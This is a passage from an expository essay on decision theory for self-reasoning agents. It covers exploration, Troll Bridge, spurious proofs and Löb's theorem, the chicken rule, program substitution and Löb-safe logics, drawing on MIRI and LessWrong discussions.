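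An agent's estimates also depend on which experience it uses. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) contrasts evidential decision theory, which picks the action that would be the best news, with causal decision theory, which picks the action with the best effects. An evidential agent built on a logical inductor conditions on taking an action for any reason. The causal version conditions on taking it *while exploring*, much as a scientist relies on randomised trials. In the two-path example, the causal version would value the right path at almost exactly 10, because it ignores trips caused by damage alone. The two versions usually agree about an action that the agent has stopped choosing, since nearly all the evidence about that action comes from exploration.

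### What exploration costs and what it misses

An agent that makes many decisions can't explore safely if some actions are disastrous. If it explores with probability 0.5% at each decision, it has a more than 99% chance of exploring at least once in 1,000 decisions. An exploratory action could be irreversible, such as shutting itself off.

Garrabrant suggested a partial remedy in the 2018 discussion. If the agent has a source of randomness and can simulate worlds in which the random outcome was different, it can explore very rarely and learn from the simulated worlds in which it explores. But this works only if the environment does not also learn from those worlds. Otherwise, the environment could reward or punish the agent in one world for what it does in another.

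Garrabrant considered another difficulty more serious. An exploring agent can take an action because it expects the best result or because the exploration rule made it, and the two may have different consequences. In one of Garrabrant's examples, the agent receives the value of the bill it takes, plus $100 multiplied by the probability that its own logical inductor gives to its taking the five. This is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor knows exactly as much as the agent. With a 1% exploration rate, the payoffs are roughly these:

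| What the agent usually does | Probability given to the five | Payoff for taking the five | Payoff for taking the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| takes the ten | 1% | $6 | $11 |
| takes the five | 99% | $104 | $109 |

The logical inductor can't predict when the agent will explore, so its prediction is the same whether or not the agent is exploring. Whatever the agent usually does, it therefore finds that the ten pays $5 more, and it learns to take the ten. It ends up with about $11 per round, when a habit of taking the five would have earned it about $104. For the same reason, an agent playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate it learns to betray. Its exploratory betrayals get high payoffs because the opponent doesn't expect them, but once betrayal becomes a habit, the opponent learns to expect it.

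A predictor powerful enough to foresee exploration would correct this mistake, but Garrabrant's second obstacle would remain. Suppose the agent sees a random bit, 0 or 1, that the predictor can't observe. The agent always gets the value of the bill it takes. If the bit is 1, it also gets up to $100, in proportion to the probability the predictor assigns to the agent taking the five *when the bit is 0*.

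When the bit is 0, the agent can gain no reward from the prediction, so it takes the ten. When the bit is 1, it can't change what it would have done on a 0, so it takes the ten again. Ignoring exploration, it gets $10 each time. A policy of taking the five on a 0 and the ten on a 1 would earn $5 half the time and $110 the other half, an average of $57.50. As in counterfactual mugging, updateless decision theory would choose that policy by going back to the probabilities the agent had before it saw the bit. Garrabrant did not know how to do this with a logical inductor, whose beliefs don't come from a fixed starting point it could return to.

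Demski and Garrabrant give a more everyday example of the gap between an exploratory action and a habit. An agent that explores, in a world where other agents also explore, applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer wants someone too honest to steal, even when theft would go unpunished. The interviewer is also an excellent judge of character or can read the agent's source code. Stealing once as an experiment may benefit the agent, since the interviewer may not foresee it or may see no point in punishing a one-off anomaly. But if the agent normally steals, the interviewer will recognise this and won't hire it.

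Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the job is worth 100 and a theft adds 20. An honest agent that steals only when exploring learns that stealing brings 120 instead of 100. If it then decides to steal whenever it can, it doesn't get the job and earns nothing. In the two-path example, exploration gave nearly the right answer because the payoff depended only on which path the agent took. Here the payoff also depends on why the agent steals. Exploration accurately shows what the agent earns by stealing at random, but the agent needs to know what it would earn by deciding to steal.

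The straight line in Gurkenglas's proposal has the same problem. Garrabrant's counterexample is matching pennies, in which each player picks heads or tails and the agent wins if the two picks match. The opponent can predict the probability that the agent picks heads, but not the actual pick. It picks heads if that probability is below one half, and tails otherwise. An agent that always picks heads or always picks tails never wins. A straight line between those two results would give zero for every mixture, yet an agent that picks heads or tails with equal probability wins half the time.

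### Copies with separate randomness

Gurkenglas explained that ε was meant to be infinitesimal, so that the exploratory actions would never happen and would only keep the calculation well defined. Garrabrant answered that this amounts to giving the agent private random bits and promising that they affect nothing else in the world. Making that promise already separates the agent from its environment.

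Garrabrant illustrated the danger with two agents that share the same source code. Each faces the five-and-ten problem, but both get nothing if they take different bills. Let p be the probability of taking the ten. PA can prove that the twins act alike, which makes the payoff 5 + 5p. If PA also proves that the other twin takes the five, the payoff becomes 5 − 5p, because an agent that takes the ten would then get nothing. Garrabrant assumed that an agent with two conflicting formulas takes the five by default. So if PA proves that both take the five, both do, and by Löb's theorem PA does prove that both take the five. The proposal stopped each agent from being certain of its own action, but a spurious proof about its twin could still mislead it.

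Gurkenglas replied that each twin has its own random bits, so neither can prove that they will act alike. Slepnev had already raised a problem with that answer in 2012, in the comments on the post about spurious proofs published under the name cousin_it. When a reader, Dmytry, suggested giving the agent a tiny chance of changing its mind to eliminate the false proofs, Slepnev objected that all copies of the agent would then need perfectly correlated randomness.

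In Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent usually takes only the opaque box, and the predictor works by running a copy of the agent. If the same random variable determines when the agent and the copy deviate, they deviate together. When the agent takes both boxes, the opaque box is therefore empty, and the agent correctly learns that taking both yields $1,000. But to give them the same variable, the designer has to know where the copies are, and finding them was part of the problem the agent was meant to solve.

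If the agent and its copy have separate random variables, the copy almost never deviates at the same time as the agent. When the agent takes both boxes at random, it nearly always finds the million and leaves with $1,001,000, so it concludes that taking both is better. Nesov's agent reached the same conclusion when it changed its action in one marked place and left the prediction unchanged.

Dmytry replied that every physical agent has some uncorrelated randomness, so a theory that can't handle it is useless. Slepnev answered that proof-based agents can handle a world with randomness in it, because their program's output is still correlated with many physical facts. The difficulty arises only if an agent *relies* on randomness to remove spurious proofs. With separate random variables, such an agent still has to work out which other parts of the world depend on its decision, which is the same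 logical question that proof-based agents face.

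## 2019: Troll Bridge and agents that weigh probabilities

An agent that explores or follows the chicken rule sometimes takes an action for a reason other than expecting it to turn out well. In 2019 Abram Demski published *Troll Bridge*, a decision problem that punishes agents for this. Demski credits all the results to Sam Eisenstat and thinks, but is not sure, that Tsvi Benson-Tilsen came up with the story.

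An agent wants to get to the other side of a stream. There is a bridge, but a troll will blow it up with the agent on it if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as faulty logic. If the agent has a good reason, the troll does nothing. The agent can also wade through the stream, which is worse than a safe crossing but better than an explosion. The payoffs are:

- crossing safely: +10
- crossing when the troll blows up the bridge: −10
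- not crossing: 0

The purely logical version, in which the troll acts only if PA is inconsistent, is Eisenstat's earlier example from *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* with new payoffs.

Demski, like Eisenstat, objects only to the proof-based agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up if the agent crossed. He accepts its refusal to cross, since it can't prove that PA is consistent.

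We might expect an agent that weighs risks against rewards to do better. It can't prove that PA is consistent either, but it can consider this very likely and take the chance.

### An agent that should take the risk

Demski's second agent gives every statement a probability. Anything PA proves gets probability 1, and anything PA refutes gets 0. To keep things simple, suppose that nothing else gets 0. The agent chooses by these rules:

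- If P(cross) = 0, cross.
- If P(not cross) = 0, don't cross.
- Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected utility, conditional on taking it. In a tie, don't cross.

The rules for probability 0 are a version of the chicken rule and cover the cases where conditional probability is undefined. If PA is sound, the agent never has to use them.

The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses *because* P(cross) = 0, so an agent that crosses because it expects to gain from crossing is safe.

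Let S be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". PA can reason about S as follows.

1. Suppose PA proves S.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. By the agent's rules, either P(cross) = 0 or crossing had the higher expected utility.
4. If P(cross) is above 0, the agent expects −10 from crossing, because it is certain of whatever PA proves. It expects 0 from not crossing. So crossing did not have the higher expected utility.
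5. The agent therefore crossed because P(cross) = 0.
6. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.

Lines 2 to 6 derive S from the assumption that PA proves S. PA therefore proves □S → S, and by Löb's theorem it proves S. The agent is now certain that it would lose 10 by crossing, so it wades through the stream.

The agent seems to make a plain mistake here. P(cross) is above 0, so if the agent had rated crossing higher and crossed for that reason, the troll would not have interfered and the agent would have got 10.

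The size of the loss from an explosion makes no difference to the proof, which uses the payoffs only at line 4, to show that an explosion is worse than not crossing. Demski points out that the agent would still refuse a crossing worth 10 if the loss were as small as 0.000001.

Suppose the agent thinks there is one chance in a million that PA is inconsistent. With the original payoffs, an ordinary calculation of the risk would be:

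0.999999 × 10 + 0.000001 × −10 = 9.99998

The agent gets −10 instead, because it conditions on crossing. By its own reasoning, it crosses only if PA has refuted the claim that it crosses, which can happen only if PA is inconsistent. Inconsistency may be extremely unlikely, but it accounts for all of the probability the agent gives to crossing, so its probability cancels out, as the cosmic ray's did in the example of the two paths.

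The rule for ties is arbitrary. Demski has the troll blow up the bridge after a tie as well, so the same proof also works for an agent that crosses in a tie. The agent only has to accept the proofs it finds and eventually find this one, which is short. It does not have to know every logical consequence of its beliefs.

### From the chicken rule to random exploration

The agent could walk across the bridge and see that nothing happens. An obvious remedy is to make it explore, so that it sometimes crosses whatever it believes. But Demski argues, in a series of small steps, that exploration is closely related to the chicken rule.

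If an agent gives probability 0 to exactly the statements that PA refutes, the original chicken rule is the same as taking any action to which the agent gives probability 0. The agent's beliefs about very unlikely actions are probably poor too, so the rule can reasonably extend to any action whose probability is below some small number ε. An agent that follows this extended rule is already exploring, and replacing its own probabilities with an outside source of randomness gives ordinary epsilon-exploration.

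Both methods also let the agent judge actions it would otherwise rule out, one through logic and the other through experience.

In the version for an exploring agent, the agent faces the bridge repeatedly. In each round, it has a small chance of exploring, which means tossing a coin to decide whether to cross. Otherwise it follows much the same rules as before. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring, since it is then not crossing because that is a good idea. The troll also blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because P(cross) = 0.

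Suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10 in some round, and that the agent crosses in that round. The agent knew that not crossing was better, so it can't have crossed because of the expected payoff. Either it was exploring or P(cross) was 0, and the troll blows up the bridge in both cases. PA therefore again proves that if crossing is provably bad, then crossing is bad. By Löb's theorem, it follows that PA proves crossing is bad.

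Exploration even gives the agent evidence for the wrong conclusion. Once the agent has accepted the proof, it crosses only when it explores, and each of those crossings ends in an explosion. To see that the bridge can be safe, it would have to cross because it expected to gain, but it doesn't expect to gain because it has accepted the proof.

### A learner that crosses for years and then stops

An agent that relies on a logical inductor doesn't have the Löbian proof at the start. Demski claims that such an agent, with exploration, might cross for a long time, reliably collecting 10 and seeming to have learned that crossing is safe. Then it would find the Löbian proof and stop crossing. Demski calls this case a little more complicated than the others and omits the proof of his claim.

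Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) gives an earlier sketch, again based mainly on Eisenstat's ideas, for a related agent. This agent first runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses the resulting beliefs to choose a policy, which determines how it uses the beliefs from a much longer run. The design handles the five-and-ten problem and counterfactual mugging, but Demski was fairly sure that it fails at the bridge. Even if the agent's early beliefs correctly favour crossing on rounds without exploration, it ends up refusing to cross. If the short run keeps lengthening from round to round, however slowly, it will eventually be long enough for the agent to find the proof.

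Demski had not checked the sketch in detail, and Paul Christiano didn't believe it. The argument holds only for "sufficiently large" rounds, and Christiano warned that this phrase needs great care when using Löb's theorem. As a test, Christiano suggested a market in which a trader with 90% of the initial wealth really wants to cross. Demski replied that if prices jump to 1 as soon as a theorem is proved, such a trader is ruined at once. If prices instead approach 1 quickly without jumping, the argument might not go through, though Demski would be surprised if it didn't.

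A comment on another post, *Musings on Exploration*, reports Eisenstat's observation that Löb's theorem no longer holds if "PA proves X" is replaced by "X has a probability of at least 0.95". The theorem's proof needs to combine a proof of X → Y with a proof of X to get a proof of Y, but if X → Y and X each have probability 0.95, Y may have a probability of only 0.90. A learner's high confidence in a statement is therefore not equivalent to an agent's proof of it. Until someone publishes the missing proof, the account of the learner that stops crossing is less certain than the result about the agent that accepts every theorem of PA.

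### The Smoking Lesion

Demski compares the problem to the Smoking Lesion, a well-known case in the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory. In this imaginary case, smoking does not cause cancer, but some people have a lesion that causes cancer and makes them more likely to smoke. Someone who would enjoy smoking has to decide whether to smoke without knowing whether they have the lesion.

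Causal decision theory recommends smoking, because smoking can't cause the lesion. But smoking is evidence of the lesion, so evidential decision theory, on the usual reading, recommends abstaining. That seems silly, since abstaining does nothing to prevent cancer.

| | Smoking Lesion | Troll Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Possible fault in the agent | a lesion | inconsistent logic |
| What the fault makes the agent do | smoke | cross |
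| Harm that the fault brings | cancer | an explosion |
| Why the agent refuses | smoking is evidence of the lesion | crossing implies inconsistent logic |

The similarity arises because both kinds of agent evaluate an action as if they had observed themselves taking it. An evidential agent adds the supposed action to what it knows and works out what the world would then be like. A proof-based agent does the same with proofs. Demski has never been satisfied with the usual set-up of the Smoking Lesion and has come to think of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion".

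Troll Bridge is more troubling than the Smoking Lesion. The description of the Smoking Lesion includes the link between smoking and cancer, so an agent that takes account of it is at least using a fact it was given. The agent at the bridge isn't told that agents who cross usually do so for bad reasons. It concludes this by reasoning about itself, and the conclusion is true of it only because it accepts the reasoning.

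### Whether the troll is unfair

*Musings on Exploration* argues that the problem is unfair. In its version, the troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent's exploration step is active. A similar troll could defeat most methods of balancing new experiments against actions that already work. For example, some methods add a bonus to an action's value for the information it would provide, and a troll could blow up the bridge whenever that bonus was large. Even a person might never learn to cross if the troll reacted to the thought of doing something unusual to see what happens. Randomised experiments are a very good way to find out what causes what, so one shouldn't expect any agent to do well in a world that punishes experimenting.

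That seems right for agents that only learn by trial and error. A typical reinforcement learner adjusts its behaviour to the rewards it receives and doesn't prove anything about itself. If the troll punishes exploration, a learner that starts with a low estimate of the value of crossing may never learn that the bridge can be safe. Demski does not count this as a true case of Troll Bridge, because a learner that starts with a high enough estimate crosses, gets 10, and carries on.

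A stricter troll could punish any crossing that a record of past successes doesn't justify. No learner could then ever cross safely, since the first success would require an earlier one. But a learner that gave up would be doing nothing wrong. Demski compares it to someone who stops putting a hand in the fire after getting burned every time.

Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) turns these cases into two tests for a real Troll Bridge. The agent must refuse to cross regardless of its initial beliefs, and there must still be a strong sense that it could cross safely. The reinforcement learner fails one test or the other, depending on the troll.

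The probabilistic version passes both. The complaint about exploration is also much weaker there, because the troll punishes only a crossing at probability 0. An agent with sound logic never makes such a crossing, but it still loses the 10.

### Is it sane to refuse?

Several readers of *Troll Bridge* thought that the proof-based agent was reasoning sensibly. As Gurkenglas explained the argument, if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It has then proved that its own logic is consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can do. The bridge therefore blows up, so the agent had better not cross.

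Demski agreed that this was a fair description and that the reasoning isn't obviously crazy, but used a chess example to show what might be wrong with it. A player sees a way to force checkmate in four moves by putting the queen in danger. The player then reasons that only poor players put their queen in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the next three moves, so the sacrifice would fail. The player should instead work out where the move leads before deciding whether it is a poor move.

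Gurkenglas was not persuaded. A weak player who has only some evidence that a queen sacrifice forces mate may be right to remember that queen sacrifices usually fail. And if a player's skill varies from day to day, a foolish-looking move can be real evidence that the player's next moves will be bad too.

Demski conceded both points and narrowed the objection. It is reasonable to expect further mistakes after a move that one already has grounds to think foolish, but not if the *only* ground is that one expects to make mistakes after it.

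The proof-based agent's reasoning might be acceptable by this standard. The agent never takes risks and can't know that the bridge is safe, so it has an independent reason to think that only a fault could make it cross. The probabilistic agent lacks that reason, because it could cross as a calculated risk. Demski therefore thought the discussion should concentrate on the probabilistic case, where the reasoning seemed "absolutely circular".

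Another commenter argued that an observer who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should conclude that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion. But the agent should not use the same conditional to decide whether to cross, since crossing would not *make* its logic inconsistent. Demski agreed with both points. This is the distinction between the two conditionals about Oswald and Kennedy, applied to the agent's own proofs.

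One reader defended the agent's apparent belief that it controls whether PA is consistent. If someone who reasons in PA saw a ball both stop and keep rolling, PA would be inconsistent, so in a sense the ball also controls whether PA is consistent. We dismiss this because we are sure it can't happen, but an agent that relies on PA has no proof that PA is consistent.

Demski replied that this confuses a contradiction in the world with a proof of a contradiction in PA. PA does prove that the ball won't both stop and not stop, so an agent that reasons in PA is certain that the world contains no contradiction. It is unsure only whether PA might prove one.

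Demski objected that it seems absurd for the agent to be sure of an explosion when, in a sense, its only reason is that it is sure, and that agents who think this way get poor results. Demski had no direct objection to the idea that an agent might control PA's consistency by doing something PA says it won't do. In the same discussion, Demski said that whether the argument counts against proof-based agents depends almost entirely on whether it is unreasonable for them to think they control what PA proves. Some supporters of those agents think that belief makes perfect sense, and so regard the problem as unfair.

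### Does the argument depend on one line of code?

Stuart Armstrong noticed that the logical version seems to depend heavily on the last line of the agent's program. The proof-based agent searches for proofs of what each action yields, and the last line keeps it off the bridge if it finds none. So if it crosses, it must have proved something in favour of crossing. If the last line made it cross by default instead, crossing would no longer imply that it had proved anything.

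Demski gave two answers. First, if the agent reasons sensibly only with the right default, a designer must choose that default in advance, and there seems to be no way to do so. Second, if the troll instead blows up the bridge whenever PA is inconsistent or the agent reaches its last line, the agent should again become certain that crossing is bad. Demski had not checked this variant in detail, and it is a slightly weaker example, because one can accuse the agent only of circular reasoning and no longer of acting as if it controlled PA.

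Tailoring the troll to each agent is fair because the troll is meant to test a particular decision theory. A theory has a problem if its own supporters would agree that the agent has no good reason for refusing to cross the bridge.

Armstrong then proposed a more general search over possible utilities, with a default action that should never matter. Demski reworked the proof for this agent and found that it still refused to cross, and Armstrong accepted this.

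Armstrong's last objection was to a step in Demski's proof for the logical version. The proof supposes that the agent crosses, then applies Löb's theorem inside that supposition. This is not valid in general, because one can't infer A → B from A → (□B → B). For example, let B be 2 + 2 = 5, and let A be □B → B. Then A → (□B → B) is just A → A, which is trivially true. But A is true because PA doesn't prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and B is false, so A → B is false.

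The gap in the logical proof can be repaired by putting its suppositions in the same order as those of the probabilistic proof. The probabilistic proof first supposes that PA proves S, then that the agent crosses. It drops both suppositions before using Löb's theorem, and S is by then a complete conditional with crossing as its premise.

### Can the agent ignore the proof?

Sauer raised what is probably the most natural objection in August 2019, before Demski had added the probabilistic version. Sauer argued that an agent that is confident, but not certain, that its logic is consistent should cross because the expected payoff is positive, which is a good reason and doesn't reveal any inconsistency.

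Demski agreed that it seems so, but answered that once an uncertain agent has seen a valid proof that crossing yields −10, it is no longer uncertain on that point. The later version of the post explains this.

A commenter in the same thread also asked what "provable" means for an agent with limited time. If it means provable in PA, the agent may not have found the proof and may cross anyway. If it means provable within the agent's own search, the agent can prove only finitely many things, and the usual form of Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Demski referred to Critch's bounded version of the theorem and admitted that this needs extra assumptions, because nothing guarantees that a limited search will find the right proof.

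Another reader suggested reasoning, "I'm generally pretty reasonable, so I think I'll do fine if I cross", and then not thinking about it any further. An agent could have an action called "stop thinking about this" and take it whenever further thought looked dangerous.

Demski objected that someone would still have to work out when the agent should stop reasoning. If it stops because it has seen the proof, it stops too late. The proof is short, so the agent would have to stop early. But an agent that learns by reasoning starts with unreliable beliefs and needs time to improve them, so if it stops early, it will often act on bad beliefs. And if it wrongly decides that a line of thought is harmful, it has no way to correct itself.

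The same reader proposed letting the agent erase a harmful line of thought and return to an earlier state. Demski replied that the agent might work out what it had erased by noticing that it was now avoiding something. Forgetting completely could be worse. For example, a predictor might reward one action and punish all others, but only if the agent realises at some point that the predictor is doing this. An agent that realises the predictor's rule and then erases the thought will act as usual and be punished, without knowing how to earn the reward.

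An agent might also avoid the problem by luck, if it never becomes quite certain of what it has proved. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski calls this interesting but unprincipled. Such loose beliefs are generally worse, since other people can profit from them by offering the agent bets. Tightening them would improve the agent's beliefs but stop it from crossing the bridge. Demski later proposed letting the agent's estimate of an action differ from what it can prove about the action.

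The reader who wanted to stop thinking doubted that even this would help, because the troll could decide that an agent who crosses despite having a proof that crossing is bad does so for a bad reason. Demski answered that such a troll would punish anyone whose estimates depart from what they can prove. The right response to that troll is not to cross, so refusing would not be paradoxical.

Demski did not offer a solution in 2019. Troll Bridge could be a reason to give up the chicken rule, since every version of the problem relies on that rule or something like it. But agents without the rule are again open to the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, which are much more common than trolls, so something else would have to block those proofs. Demski also considered that Troll Bridge may be too hard to solve, and that agents that reason about themselves may have to remain vulnerable to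 it.

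## Since 2018: changing what the agent may prove about itself

If Troll Bridge is a reason to give up the chicken rule, something else has to block spurious proofs. Most later proposals change which statements the agent tries to prove or how much a proof can affect its choice.

### Putting another program in the agent's place

The oldest idea of this kind is to ask what the universe program would return if a different program stood where the agent stands. The designer rewrites U() as U(X), with X in every place where the agent's action matters. The agent then does the following:

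1. For each action a, search for a proof of a statement of the form U(always a) = u, where "always a" is a program that returns a without any reasoning.
2. Take the action with the highest u.

With the two bills, U(always 5) is 5 and U(always 10) is 10, so the agent takes the ten. The statement "U(always 10) = 0" has no "if" clause about A(), so it can't be vacuously true. It is false whatever the agent does, so a sound system doesn't prove it. The agent can even know in advance that it will take the ten, and this knowledge doesn't lead it to a worse choice.

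One LessWrong commenter extended the idea by letting X range over all possible agents. The real agent looks for the agent that does best, proves what that agent would do, and does the same. This makes the rule "maximise utility" part of what the agent reasons about. Slepnev had to give his agent this rule as a separate instruction, because including it among the axioms produced a contradiction.

The method depends on finding every place where X belongs. *Controlling Constant Programs* writes Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem as a program that calls the agent twice, once to fill the opaque box and once to pay out. The designer could replace both calls or only the one that pays out. In either case, c denotes the contents of the opaque box.

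| Calls replaced | Value of taking only the opaque box | Value of taking both boxes | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | only the opaque box |
| only the one that pays out | c | c + 1,000 | both boxes |

The second row shows the mistake from Nesov's example with A2(). The call the designer missed also returns "both", so the agent gets only $1,000.

Here both calls have the same label, so both are easy to spot. But when one contributor required that a world program refer to the agent's choices only through its argument, a reader asked how anyone could check this. A world with a few billion people could contain a copy of the agent's code that someone has scrambled, with every symbol renamed, and run on an emulated computer inside a browser. No general procedure can decide whether two programs return the same value. Nesov also objected that knowing a correct U(X) exists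 doesn't help anyone find it, which UDT was supposed to do.

Philosophers working on the same idea face the same unsolved problem. *Cheating Death in Damascus* argues for functional decision theory, a relative of UDT that does well against accurate predictors. According to the paper, a full specification of the theory will need an account of logical counterfactuals and one of "algorithmic similarity", which would determine what counts as a copy.

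*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) uses equations in the role of U(X). Each equation relates a variable to the others it depends on, and the utility of an action is the value the equations give when one sets the action by hand. This utility is well defined before anything determines the actual action, so the agent never has to reason from a false premise about itself. But in Newcomb's problem, whoever writes the equations still has to decide whether the prediction changes with the action.

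Substitution does well at Troll Bridge when the troll acts only if PA is inconsistent. "Always cross" doesn't reason, so its crossing is no evidence about PA. An agent that gives inconsistency a one-in-a-million chance values crossing at 9.99998, the same as in the ordinary risk calculation, and crosses. The result is less clear if the troll looks at the agent's reasons, because "always cross" has none, and the problem would have to specify what the troll does to such a program.

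### Rebuilding the agent for one decision

A LessWrong contributor proposed in 2021 that an agent should reason about a separately built agent that differs from it in a single choice. The motivating example was a professor who considers slashing his own car's tyres. He is sensible, so he would do it only for an excellent reason, such as needing an excuse to miss something dreadful. If he supposes that he did it, he can infer that it was a good idea, but he learns nothing about what would happen if he slashed them now.

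The proposal adds an operation that takes an agent, a situation and a choice, and builds a new agent that makes that choice in that situation. In every other situation, the new agent runs the old agent's code, with any reference to "myself" now pointing to the new agent.

The contributor applied this to Demski and Garrabrant's cautious agent, which now does the following:

1. Search for proofs of "U(me, rebuilt to take the five) = x, and U(me, rebuilt to take the ten) = y".
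2. If the search finds such a proof with x greater than y, return 5.
3. Otherwise, return 10.

The default and the search are the same as before, but the Löbian argument no longer works. Suppose the search finds a proof that x is 5 and y is 0, so the agent takes the five. In the original design, taking the five made the claim about the ten vacuously true. Here that claim is about a different agent, which does take the ten and gets $10, so the claim is still false. PA therefore cannot prove that "this is provable" implies "this is true".

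With only one decision to make, the rebuilt agents are "always 5" and "always 10", so the proposal is the same as the substitution method. It differs when there are several decisions. In the contributor's example, an agent chooses twice between 5 and 10, and wins the corresponding prize if the choices match. If the agent were rebuilt to choose 5 first, it would still reason about its second choice, see that only another 5 wins anything, and win 5. If it were rebuilt to choose 10 first, it would win 10. The original agent therefore chooses 10 the first time, and similar reasoning leads it to choose 10 the second time. The contributor had not run the design through a theorem prover.

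A commenter agreed that the method works for the two bills but saw it as basically a causal intervention, which sets the action by hand. The commenter thought it might therefore fail on problems that proof-based UDT was meant to solve, such as the absent-minded driver, who can't tell two junctions apart. The contributor replied that the method was only meant to get very simple decisions right when the agent can prove things about itself.

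The contributor also described a case that the method gets wrong. Suppose the agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that reads its code and cooperates only if the opponent's cooperation is what makes the agent cooperate. PrudentBot is roughly of this kind, since it betrays unconditional cooperators. The agent first considers a version of itself rebuilt to cooperate. The opponent betrays that version because it would cooperate no matter what. The opponent also betrays a version rebuilt to betray, but that version loses less. The agent therefore betrays, although a program like FairBot would have reached mutual cooperation.

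The contributor accepted this. The method treats reliably making a choice as the same as committing to it beforehand, but an opponent that can read the code may treat them differently.

### A threat in place of randomness

A 2023 post, also on LessWrong, kept the material conditionals and tried to make the spurious ones hard to prove. Its author knew of random exploration as the usual remedy and wanted one that used only proofs. The agent goes through its actions one at a time. For each action a, it does the following:

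1. Search through proofs in order of length.
2. If a proof shows that A() is not a, return a at once.
3. If a proof shows that A() = a → U() = u for some number u, record u, finish checking proofs of that length, and go on to the next action.

When the agent has a value for every action, it returns the action with the highest value. This requires a universe in which PA can prove some value for each action.

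In the five-and-ten problem, the agent soon proves that taking the five yields 5 and taking the ten yields 10, because both results follow from a line or two of U(). It then takes the ten. The author called step 2 Rosser's trick, after a method the logician J. Barkley Rosser used in the 1930s to strengthen Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

Suppose the shortest proof of a value for action a has length n. PA can't have a proof of length n or less that the agent doesn't take a. If it did, the agent would find that proof and take a, and PA could prove this by following the computation, so PA would be inconsistent. The agent therefore can't reach a false value by first proving that it won't take a, from which any value would follow. To widen the margin, the author suggested continuing the search for refutations to a length such as n + 100.

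Nesov commented that this was the chicken rule, which had served the same purpose since 2011. Nesov added that agents written in provability logic don't need the rule, and that a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length makes the oracle unnecessary. The author had not known this, added a note saying so, and left the post up because of its presentation. The author thought that giving the earlier agents an oracle was a bit like cheating.

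Neither the 2023 agent nor Slepnev's 2012 agent has an oracle, but Slepnev's searches exponentially further for refutations. This matters in a universe where a long computation makes the genuine proof much longer than a spurious one. Joining the two proofs refutes the action, but the combined proof is longer than the genuine one, and the 2023 agent may stop searching well before that length, even with the extra 100.

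The agent also fails in Eisenstat's problem, the forerunner of Troll Bridge in which action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while action 2 pays 5. PA can reason as follows:

1. Suppose the agent takes action 1. It did so either because of the threat in step 2 or because it had proved a value above 5 for action 1.
2. If it was the threat, PA has proved that the agent doesn't take an action that it does take. PA can check this, so PA is inconsistent.
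3. If it was the value, PA can also verify that the agent takes action 1, so it proves that the payoff is above 5. This amounts to proving that PA is consistent, which only an inconsistent system can do.
4. In both cases PA is inconsistent, and action 1 pays 0.

The agent therefore gives action 1 a value of 0 and settles for 5.

The post ends with a joke version for people. Someone who considers jumping into a lake as they walk past must jump if they ever conclude that they definitely wouldn't. The author recommends listing the acceptable options first. Otherwise, someone who concluded that they would never scream as loudly as possible in public would have to scream or break the rule.

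### Logics in which Löb's theorem fails

A more radical approach is to weaken the agent's logic until Löb's theorem no longer holds. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, by Seth Ahrenbach, does this for logics of knowledge and belief. To keep them consistent when an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs, Ahrenbach drops positive introspection, the principle that if an agent believes X, it also believes that it believes X. Positive introspection corresponds to fact (c) in the proof of Löb's theorem, that PA proves □X → □□X, and without it the proof stops at line 5.

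The agents in Ahrenbach's logics never believe a contradiction, know only what is true, and believe whatever they know. A further axiom requires evidence for beliefs. In one version, an agent believes X only if its beliefs leave open the possibility that it knows X. Ahrenbach rejects a stronger axiom, under which an agent that believes X also believes that it knows X. Because knowledge implies belief, such an agent would also believe that it believes X, which is the positive introspection that the logics leave out. They also leave out the principle that an agent that lacks a belief knows, or believes, that it lacks it, since positive introspection follows from that too.

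Ahrenbach proves that Löb's theorem isn't derivable in this logic or in a slightly weaker one. In the counterexample, an agent in situation w considers only situation v possible, and in v it would also consider only v possible. P is false in v, so the agent doesn't believe P there, which makes "if I believe P, then P" true in v. In w, the agent therefore believes "if I believe P, then P" but doesn't believe P.

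The paper doesn't cover how an agent chooses between actions, but its logics can be applied to the five-and-ten problem. Suppose an agent takes the five if it believes that the five yields 5 and the ten yields 0. The agent can work out from its code that if it believed this, the belief would be true. By Löb's theorem, an agent using the standard logics would then have to believe it, but one using Ahrenbach's logics wouldn't, and could take the ten.

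This blocks only one way of reaching the false value. If the agent believes for any other reason that it won't take the ten, it can still infer that taking the ten would yield nothing, because the logics keep the material conditional. The designer of a proof-searching agent also can't delete the principle from PA, because there it is a theorem about what PA can prove.

An agent without Löb's theorem also loses the theorem's benefits. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) analyses DupocBot, a program much like Critch's FairBot. When DupocBot plays against a copy of itself, the statement it tries to prove is true only if its own search succeeds, so the proof that both copies cooperate relies on the bounded version of Löb's theorem.

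Critch had assumed that a proof about a proof is longer than the original by at most a constant factor. The 2026 paper instead proves a polynomial bound, which is weaker but enough for the theorem. Ahrenbach left open whether agents built on a Löb-safe logic would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Estimates that a proof does not settle

Demski suggests in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that an agent could also keep all of its logic and give proofs less influence over its choice. The agent has two estimates for each action. Its conditional expectation has to agree with whatever it has proved, but its counterfactual expectation, which it acts on, doesn't have to.

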